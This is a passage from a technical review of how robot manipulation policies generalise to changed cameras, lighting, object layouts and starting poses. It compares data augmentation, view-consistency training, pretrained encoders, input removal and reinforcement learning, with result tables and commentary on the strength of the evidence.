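In the largest of these experiments, Fei and colleagues used the changes from their own benchmark to create new demonstrations. They replayed the recorded LIBERO actions in simulated scenes with new cameras, lighting, textures and image faults, or with extra objects on the table, and kept only the attempts that still succeeded. They also reworded the instructions. This produced 22,400 demonstrations, and more than 20,000 remained after further filtering.

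They then trained the version of OpenVLA-OFT that handles all four LIBERO suites for another 100,000 steps on these data. Its success rates on LIBERO-Plus, in percentages, were:

| Factor changed in the test | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 55.6 | 92.8 | 37.2 |
| Image quality | 78.6 | 89.3 | 10.7 |
| Object layout | 68.7 | 77.6 | 8.9 |
| Starting pose of the arm | 21.7 | 30.3 | 8.6 |
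| Wording | 81.0 | 85.8 | 4.8 |
| Textures | 91.0 | 93.9 | 2.9 |
| Lighting | 92.7 | 94.9 | 2.2 |
| All tests | 67.9 | 79.5 | 11.6 |

The camera tests make up about a sixth of the benchmark, but their 37-point gain accounts for about half of the overall gain. Scores on the lighting and texture tests had little room to improve.

The new data varied every factor except the starting pose. When the starting pose changed, the policy's success rate improved only a little, to 30.3%, slightly below the 31.9% of ordinary OpenVLA-OFT, which had none of this extra training. Replaying old actions could not have supplied the missing data, because the same relative movements from another starting pose would usually take the gripper to the wrong place. A new demonstration or a planner would have to show the way back to the usual path.

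The layout data added objects but never moved the target, because Fei and colleagues considered automatically generated motions for moved targets too unreliable. The layout tests include both added objects and moved targets, so the 8.9-point gain is not evidence that the policy learnt to follow a moved bottle.

Some of the improvement might come from longer training. The comparison does not include a policy trained for another 100,000 steps on unaltered demonstrations. Longer training alone is unlikely to explain the 37-point gain on the camera tests, but it could explain part of the gain on the starting pose.

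### Whether the higher score still measures generalisation

Fei and colleagues used different extra textures, distractor arrangements and noise settings for training and testing, and the training cameras differed by 5 degrees from the test cameras. The policy therefore could not succeed by recognising images it had already seen.

But a test position 5 degrees from a training position is much more similar to the training data than one 30 degrees from the only camera in the original data. The 92.8% is therefore closer to a standard test score than to a score under a shift in camera position.

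The score is still useful to anyone who expects the camera to move within that range. For example, a warehouse operator who knows that people will knock the camera can train the policy to handle this, and it matters little to the operator whether the result counts as generalisation.

Leaving one kind of change out of training entirely is a better test of whether training on some changes prepares a policy for others. Fei and colleagues withheld changes in starting pose and found a gain of 8.6 points on them. In Wang's experiment, varying one feature helped little or not at all with the others. In the experiments so far, training on synthetic changes has mainly taught policies to tolerate those particular changes.

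### Pictures edited or generated by image models

Image models can vary the scenes in recordings from a real robot, without a simulator. ROSIE and GenAug, both from 2023, used text-guided diffusion models to repaint parts of robot images with new objects, distractors or backgrounds while keeping the recorded actions. With this method, a developer can add a marble counter or a cluttered kitchen by describing it in text instead of building it.

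As with other augmentations, the recorded action must still be correct for a generated image, but this is harder to check. A colour filter cannot move a cup, whereas an image model might redraw the cup's handle a centimetre to the left or place a new object in the gripper's path, which would make the recorded action wrong. If the model edits each frame separately, a newly generated counter may also change from one frame to the next. A video model can keep the counter consistent, but if it draws the handle in the wrong place in every frame, the policy would still learn the wrong action.

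Image models can also generate a view from another camera position, as Xing and colleagues did in their experiment with two bags. The generated views produced a 35-point gain, with a 95% interval of about 5 to 58 points based on 20 trials per version. These views matched the two camera positions in the test, so the experiment did not show whether they would help with a third.

### Teaching a policy to act the same from different views

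Moving the camera greatly reduces a policy's success, so researchers have developed separate remedies for this problem. The simplest is to film from more positions, but in Huang and colleagues' experiments this lowered pi-0.5's success in the standard view. They then found a way to avoid this drop.

Huang and colleagues reset the simulator to 338,575 recorded moments and rendered each from both the standard camera and a moved one. Both images show the same physical state, so the correct action is the same for each. They compared ordinary training on these pairs with training that also penalised the policy for producing different outputs for the two views. The last two rows are averages over three training runs.

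| Fine-tuning data and method | Standard camera | Moved camera |
|---|---|---|
| Standard camera only | 91.1 | 16.8 |
| Public data from moved cameras | 78.7 | 74.7 |
| Paired views, ordinary training | 93.6 | 79.8 |
| Paired views, penalty for disagreement | 94.2 | 87.2 |

Ordinary training on the pairs was enough to restore the score from the standard view, perhaps because every pair included that view. Training on varied camera positions therefore need not reduce success from the standard one.

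The penalty uses the way that pi-0.5 generates actions. Its network repeatedly outputs a velocity that moves a random action sequence towards a usable motion. For one moment, let $u$ be the velocity that training asks for, $v_0$ the output for the standard view and $v_p$ the output for the moved view. If $\bar v$ is the average of the two outputs and $\delta$ is half their difference, the ordinary loss splits into two parts:

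$$\tfrac12\big(\lVert v_0-u\rVert^2+\lVert v_p-u\rVert^2\big)=\lVert\bar v-u\rVert^2+\lVert\delta\rVert^2$$

Ordinary training therefore already discourages disagreement between the views. The new penalty is proportional to $\lVert v_p-v_0\rVert^2$, which equals $4\lVert\delta\rVert^2$. With Huang and colleagues' settings, it makes disagreement count about 2.8 times as much as in ordinary training and leaves the first part of the loss unchanged. In preliminary runs, making the penalty five times as strong lowered the camera score from 80.9% to 68.1%.

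Huang and colleagues also tested whether the pairing itself mattered, by keeping the correct action for every image but applying the penalty to views of different moments. The camera score fell to 25.8% and the standard score to 50.8%. This is to be expected, because a policy that has to produce similar outputs at unrelated moments drifts towards the same average action everywhere. The result also shows that not every way of smoothing the policy's output helps. Filming separate demonstrations from different cameras would not provide suitable pairs, since the robot and objects are never in exactly the same state twice.

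The 87.2% has the same limitation as Fei and colleagues' 92.8%, because the training and test cameras came from the same range. Huang and colleagues therefore repeated the training twice with part of each range withheld. The penalty improved success beyond the trained range when the camera moved sideways around the scene, moved further away or turned on the spot. It reduced success when the camera rose to 15 degrees after training at 8. Training with the penalty on these restricted ranges also lowered success in the standard view.

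A further test of the method used a real robot, which had to put a battery in a box, close a laptop and take headphones off a stand. Three synchronised cameras filmed 70 demonstrations per task. With a single camera at one of those three positions, the ordinarily trained policy succeeded in 80 of 90 rollouts and the penalised policy in 79. At three new positions, they succeeded in 48 and 67 of 90. The generalisation gap was therefore about 36 percentage points with ordinary training and 13 with the penalty. At the new positions, the penalised policy's success rate was 21 points higher, with a 95% interval of roughly 7 to 34 if the rollouts are independent.

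The headphones task was the hardest from the new camera positions, with 5 successes in 30 for ordinary training and 14 in 30 for the penalised policy. Huang and colleagues attribute many of the remaining failures to views in which the thin headband is hidden or its depth is hard to judge, and agreement between views cannot recover information that is missing from the current image.

### Giving the policy positions in space

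Another approach is to measure where the camera is and give the policy that information. *An Empirical Study on What Matters for Viewpoint-Generalizable Policies* (Nakura, Krishna and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of doing this with the same image encoder and action-generating network.

One method adds the camera rays to the policy's input, as numbers that specify the line in space along which the camera sees each part of the image. Another method uses depth measurements to turn the camera images into a cloud of coloured points, then renders that cloud from fixed virtual cameras, so the policy always receives views from the same positions. The rendered images have holes where the real cameras saw nothing.

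The method that Nakura and colleagues favour labels each patch of the image with its position relative to the robot's base. It labels the gripper and the planned actions in the same coordinates. The network then compares these elements with a rotary encoding, which rotates their internal features by angles that depend on position. If $q$ and $k$ are the features of two elements at positions $p_i$ and $p_j$, the comparison has the form

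$$(R(p_i)\,q)^\top R(p_j)\,k = q^\top R(p_j-p_i)\,k$$

The right side contains only the difference between the positions. When the camera moves, the bottle appears elsewhere in the image, but its offset from the gripper in the robot's coordinates stays the same.

The main test was opening a simulated cabinet, with 989 demonstrations filmed by randomly placed cameras and a wrist camera. The score is the angle to which the policy opened the door, as a percentage of the angle the expert reached. The other two tasks, moving a can and fitting a square part, are scored by success rate. The test cameras came from the same distribution as the training cameras, except in the last column.

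| Information about position | Cabinet, fixed cameras | Cabinet, random cameras | Can, random cameras | Square part, random cameras | Cabinet, cameras outside the training range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place in the image only | 59.1 | 39.5 | 68.7 | 24.0 | – |
| Camera rays | 63.6 | 39.5 | 68.0 | 22.7 | 29.8 |
| Fixed virtual views | 59.1 | 52.8 | 62.0 | 32.0 | 45.6 |
| Positions relative to the robot | 69.1 | 64.4 | 96.7 | 29.3 | 51.4 |

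With random cameras, giving the policy information about the camera rays made almost no difference. Nakura and colleagues argue that a policy needs the positions of objects in the image relative to the robot, and that the camera's own location is less useful. The comparison only partly supports this, because the two better methods also use depth measurements and the camera-ray method does not. Depth cannot explain the whole result, however, since the fixed virtual views also used it and scored lower on average.

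Keeping many separate image patches was equally important. When Nakura and colleagues compressed the image into one short summary before choosing actions, the average over the three tasks with random cameras fell from 63.5 to between 37 and 40. The choice of image encoder changed this average by at most about 6 points.

No method fully solved the problem of unfamiliar cameras. Outside the training range, the score for robot-relative positions fell by 13 points. The score for virtual views fell by only 7 points, but it started lower and remained behind. The best method also needs a calibrated camera and a depth map. It tolerated errors of about a centimetre in the camera's position and about a degree in its angle, but performed worse as the depth measurements became noisier.

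Nakura and colleagues also trained policies on simulated microwaves with varied cameras and surroundings, then ran the policies on a real robot without further training. Over 30 trials with three pairs of camera positions, the policy with robot-relative positions grasped the handle more often and opened the door further than the other two policies. All the trials involved the same category of object.

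### Changing how the policy expresses its actions

A policy can also predict movements in the camera's coordinates, so that "left in the image" always means the same command. The system then converts the movement into the robot's coordinates, which, as Huang and colleagues point out, requires knowing exactly where the camera is.

Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads*, avoid this requirement by having the network choose the coordinates itself. At each step, it looks at the scene and predicts a rotation $R_t$. It composes a movement $\Delta x_t^{\text{local}}$ in the rotated coordinates from a small set of learned components, and then converts it back:

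$$\Delta x_t = R_t\,\Delta x_t^{\text{local}}$$

The idea is that pulling open two drawers that face different ways can become the same movement in suitably chosen coordinates. Training compares only the final movement with the demonstration, so nobody has to label the right rotation.

On LIBERO-Plus, Yang and colleagues report success rates of 69.7% with the camera moved and 66.0% with a new starting pose, which they compare with 59.7% and 37.2% in Fei and colleagues' first results for OpenVLA-OFT. The starting-pose result is especially interesting because training on 20,000 altered demonstrations had barely helped with new starting poses.

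It is unclear whether the rotated coordinates caused the gain. The network still has to infer the rotation from an image without knowing the camera's position. The policy also scored 98.3% under new lighting, compared with 85.8% for OpenVLA-OFT, and there is no obvious reason why rotated coordinates should help with lighting. Some of the improvement may come from other differences between the two models.

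Yang and colleagues removed the parts of their method one at a time, but only on standard LIBERO. The average success rate there rose from 93.8% with an ordinary output to 97.7% with the full method, and the rotation alone accounted for 0.9 points of this. Repeating the comparison with moved cameras and new starting poses would show whether the choice of coordinates makes the policy more robust.

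## Experiments with pretrained vision models and restricted inputs

Two other remedies do not change the demonstrations. One builds the policy on a vision model pretrained on far more varied images than a robot laboratory can record. The other withholds inputs that the policy could use as shortcuts, such as the background or the arm's joint readings. Pretraining has raised success in changed scenes in several recent experiments, but large gaps often remain and fine-tuning can erode the pretrained features. Withholding an input can almost close the gap for one kind of change but leave the policy unable to cope with another.

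### Early results with pretrained features

A vision encoder turns an image into a list of numbers, called features, from which the rest of the policy computes an action. If the encoder learns only from 50 demonstrations with a bottle on one table, nothing in its training requires it to represent the bottle separately from the tablecloth. CLIP was trained to match hundreds of millions of internet images with their captions, so its features for a bottle should depend less on the table underneath.

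In an early test of pretrained encoders, Xie and colleagues trained policies in Factor World on features from CLIP and from R3M, an encoder trained on videos of people handling objects. Both sets of policies did well in the training scenes, but large generalisation gaps remained for many factors. When the objects had new textures, however, policies using CLIP performed better than those using an encoder trained from scratch.

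Other early results were mixed. *Pre-trained Visual Representations Generalize Where it Matters in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jones, Zhou and Pattinson, 2025) lists fourteen studies of pretrained encoders for control. Of the seven that involve imitation learning, only two report results on generalisation, and both found an improvement. *All-For-One* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes the benefit of such encoders over small networks trained from scratch as usually marginal and sometimes negative.

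One possible reason is that a general-purpose encoder encodes both the bottle and the tablecloth. The part of the policy that chooses actions still learns from the original demonstrations, and if the tablecloth predicts the action in those demonstrations, it can use the tablecloth's features.

### Encoders trained for manipulation

Lee and colleagues tried to make the features more relevant to the task. They used large vision models to estimate a depth map and produce a mask marking the target object, then trained a teacher policy on both along with the camera image. Next, they trained a small student policy, which received only the camera image, to copy the recorded actions and produce features like the teacher's. They gradually reduced the weight on matching the teacher's features.

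On a real arm with 35 demonstrations for each of three tasks, the student scored 64.5% in familiar scenes and 52.6% in changed ones. An ACT policy of the same size, trained without the teacher, scored 58.8% and 43.3%. Theia, an encoder trained on ordinary photographs to combine knowledge from several vision models, scored 58.5% and 43.1%. Scores fell by about 12 points for the student and 15 for the others. The scores in changed scenes have a reported spread of about 5 points for both the student and ACT, so this is only moderate evidence that the student is more robust. The changes included new desk mats, lighting, clutter and object positions, and the published averages do not separate their effects.

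Sharma, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Action-Image Pre-training for Visuomotor Control*, used 32,041 hours of first-person video of people at work. They estimated the positions of the hands and trained an encoder, CAIP, to match each image and its description with the hand movements that followed. They then froze the encoder and trained a policy on its features, with up to 200 demonstrations per task for a robot with two many-fingered hands. These are the average scores on three tasks, with 12 trials per task in each condition:

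| Encoder | Unchanged | Extra lamp | Dimmed light | Two distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAIP | 81.3 | 51.4 | 43.1 | 52.8 |
| MVP | 52.1 | 5.6 | 17.4 | 9.7 |
| Qwen3.5 | 36.1 | 22.2 | 24.3 | 28.5 |

CAIP scored highest in every condition, but its gaps were 28 to 38 points. The encoder from the Qwen3.5 vision-language model had gaps of 8 to 14 points, though its scores started much lower. MVP had also learnt from first-person video, by filling in missing parts of images. When Sharma and colleagues added a lamp, MVP's score for dispensing soap fell from 93.8% to 8.3%, while CAIP's fell from 100% to 93.8%. Training on varied images was therefore not enough to make MVP's features robust.

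Sharma and colleagues trained CAIP starting from an existing encoder, SigLIP 2. In unchanged scenes, CAIP averaged 76.0% across their six tasks, compared with 43.4% for SigLIP 2. They did not test SigLIP 2 under new lighting or with distractors, so the experiment does not show how much the extra training improved robustness.

Researchers have also used human video to train the whole policy. In *CLAP*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compressed robot motions into a vocabulary of 256 action codes. They then trained a network to infer these codes from the change between two video frames, so that they could label human videos with approximate robot actions. They trained a VLA model on the robot data and the labelled human videos, and added a separate network for continuous motion.

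The resulting policy packed a doll into a box and closed the lid in 7 of 10 trials in the familiar scene. It also closed the lid in 7 of 10 trials under each of three changes: a patterned tablecloth, different lighting and a new object. Pi-0.5 succeeded in 6 of 10 trials in the familiar scene and in 5 or 6 of 10 under each change. Neither policy did much worse under these changes, but the samples are too small to show which is more robust.

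Human video helped most clearly with choosing the right object. When the instruction named a new combination of flowers for a bouquet, the policy succeeded in 2 of 20 trials without additional human videos and 9 of 20 with them, an improvement of 35 percentage points (95% interval about 7 to 57). It reached for the wrong flower in eight trials without the videos and in none with them. The added videos covered all five types of flower, so the result mainly shows that human video can replace some robot demonstrations. It is weaker evidence that the policy can handle flowers missing from all its data.

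### Pretraining on robot demonstrations

Pretraining on robot demonstrations can cover both vision and action. In *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (2025), a team at the Toyota Research Institute trained diffusion policies on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations, drawn from public data and more than 500 of its own tasks. The team fine-tuned these "large behavior models" on individual tasks and compared them with policies trained from scratch on the same tasks. For each task, policy and condition, it ran 50 rollouts on real robots, in blind, randomised trials, and 200 in simulation.

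On 16 simulated tasks that were also in the pretraining data, the fine-tuned model did significantly better than the single-task policy on three in normal conditions and ten in changed ones, and significantly worse on one in each condition. The number of significant differences measures robustness only indirectly, partly because of ceiling effects, but the difference in average success also widened when the scenes changed.

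The trials on real robots give less support for a growing advantage. The fine-tuned model did significantly better in two of three comparisons in normal conditions and in two of five in changed conditions. The analysis also leaves out variation between training runs. After finishing the evaluations, the team found an error in how it had scaled the pretraining data.

In one simulated task, the fine-tuned model was meant to turn a cup upside down, but in 89 of 200 normal rollouts the robot never left its starting pose. The team did not see this behaviour in the changed scenes.

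### How fine-tuning can erode pretrained features

The fine-tuning objective does nothing to preserve knowledge that the demonstrations do not require. In *Don't Blind Your VLA*, Kachaev, Kolosov and colleagues (2025) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic, the vision-language model it was built on. They instructed OpenVLA to put a carrot on the board showing a named picture, such as a traffic sign, an arrow or a blue shape. Prismatic only had to state whether the board was there and whether it was on the left, in the centre or on the right.

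OpenVLA did much worse than Prismatic in nearly every category, but about as well on colours. Moving the carrot was the same in every category, so its difficulty cannot explain why OpenVLA did worse in the others. Kachaev and colleagues suggest that training on robot data preserved knowledge of colours because robot tasks often require it, but rarely require knowledge of traffic signs. OpenVLA's attention was also spread over irrelevant parts of the image, and its features for cups, bottles and knives overlapped, whereas Prismatic's formed separate groups.

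A policy that has forgotten how to recognise traffic signs may still work at a new table. To test whether such forgetting affects robot performance, Kachaev and colleagues added an alignment loss, a penalty that kept OpenVLA's features for each image close to those of a frozen vision model. Success rates in changed scenes improved by up to 10% relative to ordinary fine-tuning, so a rate of 50% would rise to at most 55%.

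A new action-generating network, or action expert, can cause additional damage. If $\theta$ stands for the weights of the pretrained model and $z$ for the features it passes to the expert, the action loss $\mathcal{L}$ changes those weights according to

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\theta}=\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial z}\,\frac{\partial z}{\partial\theta}$$

The first factor depends on the expert's weights, which are random at the start, so the early updates to the pretrained model are partly arbitrary. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), these updates can damage the model's knowledge and slow its training.

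*Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) proposes blocking this gradient. The expert still receives $z$, but training treats $z$ as a constant, so the expert's errors do not change $\theta$. As *FineART* (2026) explains, this changes which weights training updates but not the network's computation. The pretrained model still has to learn what matters for control, so it is trained separately to predict the actions as discrete tokens. According to the 2025 paper, blocking the gradient makes sense only with this extra training.

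Most of the evidence for blocking the gradient concerns language. *LabVLA* (2026) reports that letting the gradient through made its model's features less reliable, and warns that this can make a model worse at following instructions and locating rare laboratory instruments. According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), a version of pi-0.5 and its successor pi-0.6 block the gradient and keep their ability to follow instructions. But the ordinary pi-0.5, which doesn't block the gradient, also kept this ability better than pi-0 did, so other parts of the training must matter too.

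Blocking can lower the standard score. Zhang and colleagues compared it with ordinary fine-tuning and with their own method, Knowledge Matching, which adds a penalty when the model's probabilities for the next action code move away from those of a frozen copy. The last two columns are success rates for picking and placing on a real robot:

| Fine-tuning method | LIBERO | Familiar objects | New objects |
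|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked gradients | 88.3 | 75 | 65 |
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 85 | 60 |
| Knowledge Matching | 97.2 | 85 | 70 |

With 2,000 LIBERO rollouts per method, the loss of about 8 points from blocking is unlikely to be due to chance. The results with new objects are much less certain. If each comes from 20 trials, as in the main experiment, the three methods succeeded 13, 12 and 14 times.

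Developers can also retrain only part of the encoder. Jones and colleagues tested this on policies that learnt simulated grasping and driving from rewards. Updating the last quarter of the encoder's layers gave better average performance under the most severe changes, such as night-time fog, than freezing or updating all of them. The researchers trained each version three times per environment. The result may not carry over to policies that copy demonstrations.

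Freezing the whole encoder preserves its features, but the controller can still learn to use them wrongly. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) taught a robot pairs of skills, each with a different object, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana back. They froze pi-0.5's vision-language model because full fine-tuning overfitted severely on 16 demonstrations per skill. The policy scored 95.8% on the original skill-object pairings but 38.2% when the instructions swapped the skills. It usually went to the named object and then performed the skill demonstrated with that object. OTTER, another policy with a frozen encoder, fell from 93.8% to 30.6%. Both policies could recognise the objects, but their controllers had learnt to choose the skill based on the object.

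### Removing proprioception

If a policy can use a shortcut only through one input, developers can block the shortcut by removing that input. Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2025), a different group from the developers of ACT, tried this with proprioception in *Do You Need Proprioceptive States in Visuomotor Policies?*. They fine-tuned pi-0 on 300 demonstrations of putting a pen in a holder, all on a table 80 centimetres high. The policy succeeded in all 30 trials at that height, but in none of the 30 trials at 72 centimetres or the 30 at 90 centimetres.

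In the demonstrations, the gripper always closed at about the same height above the floor. The policy could learn to close at that height from the proprioceptive reading alone, without judging from the image how far away the pen was. To check whether the reading caused the failure, Zhao and colleagues kept the same policy but corrected the reported height for the change in table height. The policy then succeeded in all 60 trials at the new heights.

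They next trained "state-free" policies, which don't use proprioception, and found a similar improvement with three designs. Each score in this table is the average success rate over 60 trials. In the sideways tests, they moved the pen holder by 5 or 10 centimetres.

| Policy | New heights, with proprioception | New heights, without | Moved sideways, with | Moved sideways, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
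| pi-0 | 0 | 98 | 0 | 58 |
| ACT | 0 | 93 | 8 | 52 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0 | 87 | 0 | 53 |

Other remedies helped pi-0 less at the new heights. Adding random errors of up to 5 centimetres to the height readings during training raised its success rate to 63%. Collecting 30 demonstrations at each of ten table heights, from 75 to 84 centimetres, raised it to only 12%, perhaps because both test heights were outside that range.

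The method also depends on how the policy expresses its actions. When the table rises by 10 centimetres and the gripper rises with it, a camera on the wrist sees the same view of the pen as before. The correct movement relative to the gripper is also the same, so the policy can reuse what it learnt. This does not work if the policy outputs changes in joint angles, because the gripper's movement $\Delta p$ depends on the current angles $\theta$ as well as on the change:

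$$\Delta p=f(\Delta\theta,\theta)$$

The same change in joint angles moves the gripper differently at a new height. State-free policies that output joint angles or absolute gripper positions failed every test at new heights and positions.

Without proprioception, the cameras have to show everything the policy needs. Zhao and colleagues put two wide-angle cameras (about 120 degrees each) on the wrist, one above the gripper and one below. With only an overhead camera, the state-free pi-0 succeeded in 22% of trials at new heights and 13% with the holder moved sideways. Adding the two wrist cameras raised these rates to 98% and 58%, and removing the overhead camera then raised both to 100%.

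The overhead camera worsened the policy's performance because the camera stayed still when the table or the holder moved, which made its images unlike those in training. With the table at 100 centimetres, the policy failed every trial with the overhead view and succeeded in every trial without it. Removing a camera can therefore help more than adding one if the remaining cameras show the whole task.

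Removing proprioception barely changed performance in familiar scenes. On LIBERO, pi-0 scored 93.8% with it and 94.5% without. However, removing it may make a policy more sensitive to appearance. Zhao and colleagues warn that a state-free policy may need more fine-tuning when the background changes, and that an arm not involved in the task sometimes moves when something unfamiliar appears in its camera's view. Their main tests change geometry, so they do not measure how much robustness to background changes the policy loses.

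### Crops, masks and point clouds

A visual bottleneck lets only part of the image reach the policy. In Seeker, the second network that Zhuang and colleagues used to guide image augmentation, the bottleneck is a crop. Seeker starts with the task and the arm's position and attends to features from a frozen vision model three times, with each pass guiding the next. It then crops the external camera's image to the region that received about 80% of its attention. It learns which region matters by predicting the demonstrated actions, so nobody has to label it.

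In simulation with 100 demonstrations per task, policies with Seeker's crops averaged 62.6% over six tasks, compared with 32.5% for whole images and 42.6% for crops based on where the gripper tended to stop or close. When Zhuang and colleagues gave the policy the pretrained features directly, without a crop, it averaged at most 41.6%. When they gave it the whole image and the crop's location, it averaged 39.4%. Most of Seeker's benefit therefore came from removing the rest of the image.

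In Zhuang and colleagues' trials on a real robot, the gripper-based crops averaged 48.3% in familiar scenes and 20.0% under new lighting and backgrounds, 28 and 40 points below Seeker respectively. A crop helps only if it contains what the policy needs, and the gripper-based method sometimes cropped the wrong place when the robot carried coffee beans on a spoon, because the gripper neither opened nor closed at the cup. Seeker can also fail to learn where to look if the target barely moves between demonstrations, since the policy may then predict the actions well enough from proprioception.

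Masks from general-purpose vision models can remove the background more precisely, but they also introduce errors. Lee and colleagues examined 150 rollouts of their teacher policy on a simulated task with a robotic hand. The policy succeeded in 88 of the 101 rollouts in which the masks and depth maps stayed accurate, and in 22 of the 49 with at least one error. Some of the rollouts with errors may have been harder for other reasons. But across all seven simulated tasks, replacing the estimates with perfect masks and depth raised the teacher's average from 87.1% to 94.4%.

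The student, which had learnt from the teacher's features, averaged 92.6% on those tasks without any masks or depth maps at run time. In one real trial, a wrong mask misled the teacher. The target was a yellow toy chicken that was mostly hidden at the start, but the vision model marked a yellow box instead, and the robot kept pursuing the box for the rest of the trial.

Point clouds give measured positions in space instead of a flat image, so a policy can discard the background by location. Developers often remove everything outside a manually chosen workspace. When Zhuang and colleagues also removed the points outside Seeker's crop, success on three simulated tasks rose by an average of 30.3 percentage points with 200 demonstrations per task. The point-cloud policy still performed worse overall than their image-based policies. These tests show that filtering makes a task easier to learn,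 but they used familiar scenes, so they do not measure its effect on the generalisation gap.

### Passing on only "where" and "what"

Tsagkas and colleagues went further in separating an object's location from the skill to use on it. Their policy, w²VLA, receives the instruction as two phrases, such as "banana" and "rotate 90°". A frozen vision-language model compares the object's name with each patch of the image and produces a heatmap of where the object is. The controller receives the heatmap first and then a representation of the skill. It also receives a compressed description of the image, but the researchers hide this half of the time during training so that the controller learns to work without it.

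w²VLA scored 91.7% in the test with swapped skills, close to its 95.1% on the original pairs. For one of the four skill pairs, the score on swapped skills fell from 94.4% to 58.3% without the random hiding, and to 55.6% when the controller received the skill before the location.

Tsagkas and colleagues then trained the policy on standard LIBERO and tested it on LIBERO-Plus. The scores for pi-0.5 come from another paper.

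| Change | pi-0.5 | OTTER | w²VLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96.9 | 77.2 | 88.6 |
| Lighting | 96.1 | 70.8 | 87.0 |
| Textures | 95.2 | 68.6 | 87.5 |
| Object layout | 86.0 | 52.3 | 67.3 |
| Starting pose | 76.6 | 47.6 | 59.9 |
| Camera | 72.0 | 49.1 | 9.8 |
| All tests | 84.6 | 51.4 | 69.7 |

New lighting and textures barely affected w²VLA, partly because Tsagkas and colleagues took the object locations from the simulator, so these were correct whatever the lighting. They did this because some LIBERO objects do not look like their names (the "cream cheese" is a plain blue box), and the vision-language model could not find them. The scores show that the controller tolerates a new appearance when it has the correct location, but not that the vision-language model would find the object under different lighting.

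The location was also correct when the camera moved, yet success fell to 9.8%. The heatmap gives the object's location in the image, and the controller had learnt which movement went with each location for one camera position. OTTER lost 28 points under the same change, and w²VLA lost 79. Making the controller depend more on the heatmap protected it from changes in appearance but made it more vulnerable to changes in viewpoint.

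Tsagkas and colleagues suggest using depth and camera calibration to convert the heatmap into positions relative to the robot, much as Nakura and colleagues' best method does, but they have not yet tested this with w²VLA.

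## Experiments with reinforcement learning and changes at run time

The remedies so far change the demonstrations, the pretraining or the inputs, but the policy still learns mainly by copying. In reinforcement learning, the policy attempts the task and receives a reward when it succeeds, and training makes the actions that led to success more likely. In experiments, this practice has helped most when the arm starts in a new pose or an object moves, and much less when only the scene's appearance changes. Other methods act while the policy runs, for example by editing its camera images or adding a planner that decides what it should do next. These methods can raise success rates in changed scenes, but they add delay and can cause new kinds of failure.

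### Why practice could help

OpenVLA learns by making the demonstrated actions more probable. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gives each recorded action, averaged over the demonstrations. A common form of reinforcement learning minimises a similar expression:

$$-\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi}\Big[\sum_t A_t\,\log\pi(a_t\mid o_t,l)\Big]$$

Here the average is over rollouts $\tau$ that the policy itself produced. The advantage $A_t$ estimates how much better the outcome was after action $a_t$ than the policy's usual outcome from that point. Behaviour cloning is the special case where a demonstrator produces the rollouts and every $A_t$ equals 1.

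The demonstrations used to train a cloned policy may not show what to do after a missed grasp, because demonstrators seldom miss. Practice with reinforcement learning addresses compounding errors directly, because the policy misses often and earns the reward when it reopens the gripper and tries again successfully.

Reinforcement learning may not help a policy handle a new tablecloth. If every practice rollout uses the same table, a shortcut that works at that table earns the same reward as the right cue. Once every rollout succeeds, the policy has no differences in outcome to learn from.

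### Vision, semantics and execution

In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared reinforcement learning with imitation learning on a simulated task of putting an object on a plate. Both methods started from OpenVLA and used training scenes with 16 table appearances, 16 objects and varied object and plate positions. One policy learned to imitate 16,000 demonstrations from a motion planner, enough that adding more no longer helped. The other imitated 140 demonstrations and then trained by reinforcement learning, with a small reward for holding the right object and a larger one for placing it on the plate.

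These are the average success rates over three random seeds, with the generalisation gaps in points:

| Kind of change | Change | Copying | Practice | Gap, copying | Gap, practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| – | None | 78.1 | 93.8 | – | – |
| Vision | New table appearance | 71.9 | 84.4 | 6.2 | 9.4 |
| Vision | Strong texture over objects and arm | 55.7 | 63.0 | 22.4 | 30.8 |
| Vision | Strong texture over the whole image | 50.5 | 66.7 | 27.6 | 27.1 |
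| Semantics | New objects | 45.3 | 71.4 | 32.8 | 22.4 |
| Semantics | New receptacles | 61.5 | 75.0 | 16.6 | 18.8 |
| Semantics | Reworded instructions | 67.2 | 89.1 | 10.9 | 4.7 |
| Execution | New object and plate positions | 56.8 | 80.7 | 21.3 | 13.1 |
| Execution | New starting pose of the arm | 33.9 | 79.7 | 44.2 | 14.1 |
| Execution | Object moved during the rollout | 28.6 | 74.5 | 49.5 | 19.3 |

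Practice raised the success rate in every test, but it did not reduce the loss from visual changes. Over the five visual tests, including two milder ones not in the table, both policies lost about 18% of their successes. In the semantic tests, practice narrowed the gap for new objects and reworded instructions but not for new receptacles.

The largest improvements were in execution. Practice reduced the gap for new starting poses from 44 points to 14, even though the arm started every training rollout in the same pose with either method. Plots of the training data suggest this was because the arm passed through a wider region and more gripper orientations during practice than in the demonstrations, so an unfamiliar starting pose was more likely to resemble one it had already been in. With practice, the policy also learnt to recover from failed grasps, whereas the cloned policy continued its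 motion after missing the object.

Some of this advantage may come from the demonstrations used to train the cloned policy. The motion planner's recordings probably contained no recoveries. Human demonstrations, or demonstrations with deliberate disturbances, might have taught the policy more. Liu, Gao and colleagues acknowledge that planner data may lack the variety of human data. They tested only one type of task, entirely in simulation, and did not move the camera.

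The practice runs took about 42 hours on one A100 graphics card. Practice on a real robot would also require someone or something to reset the scene, detect success and prevent damage.

### A policy that gained little from practice

Reinforcement learning did not show the same benefit in the LIBERO-Plus results. RIPT-VLA, a model related to OpenVLA-OFT, had further training by reinforcement learning, but in Fei and colleagues' first results it scored within 3 points of OpenVLA-OFT on every factor. With a new starting pose, where practice had helped so much in the pick-and-place study, RIPT-VLA scored 36.7% and OpenVLA-OFT 37.2%.

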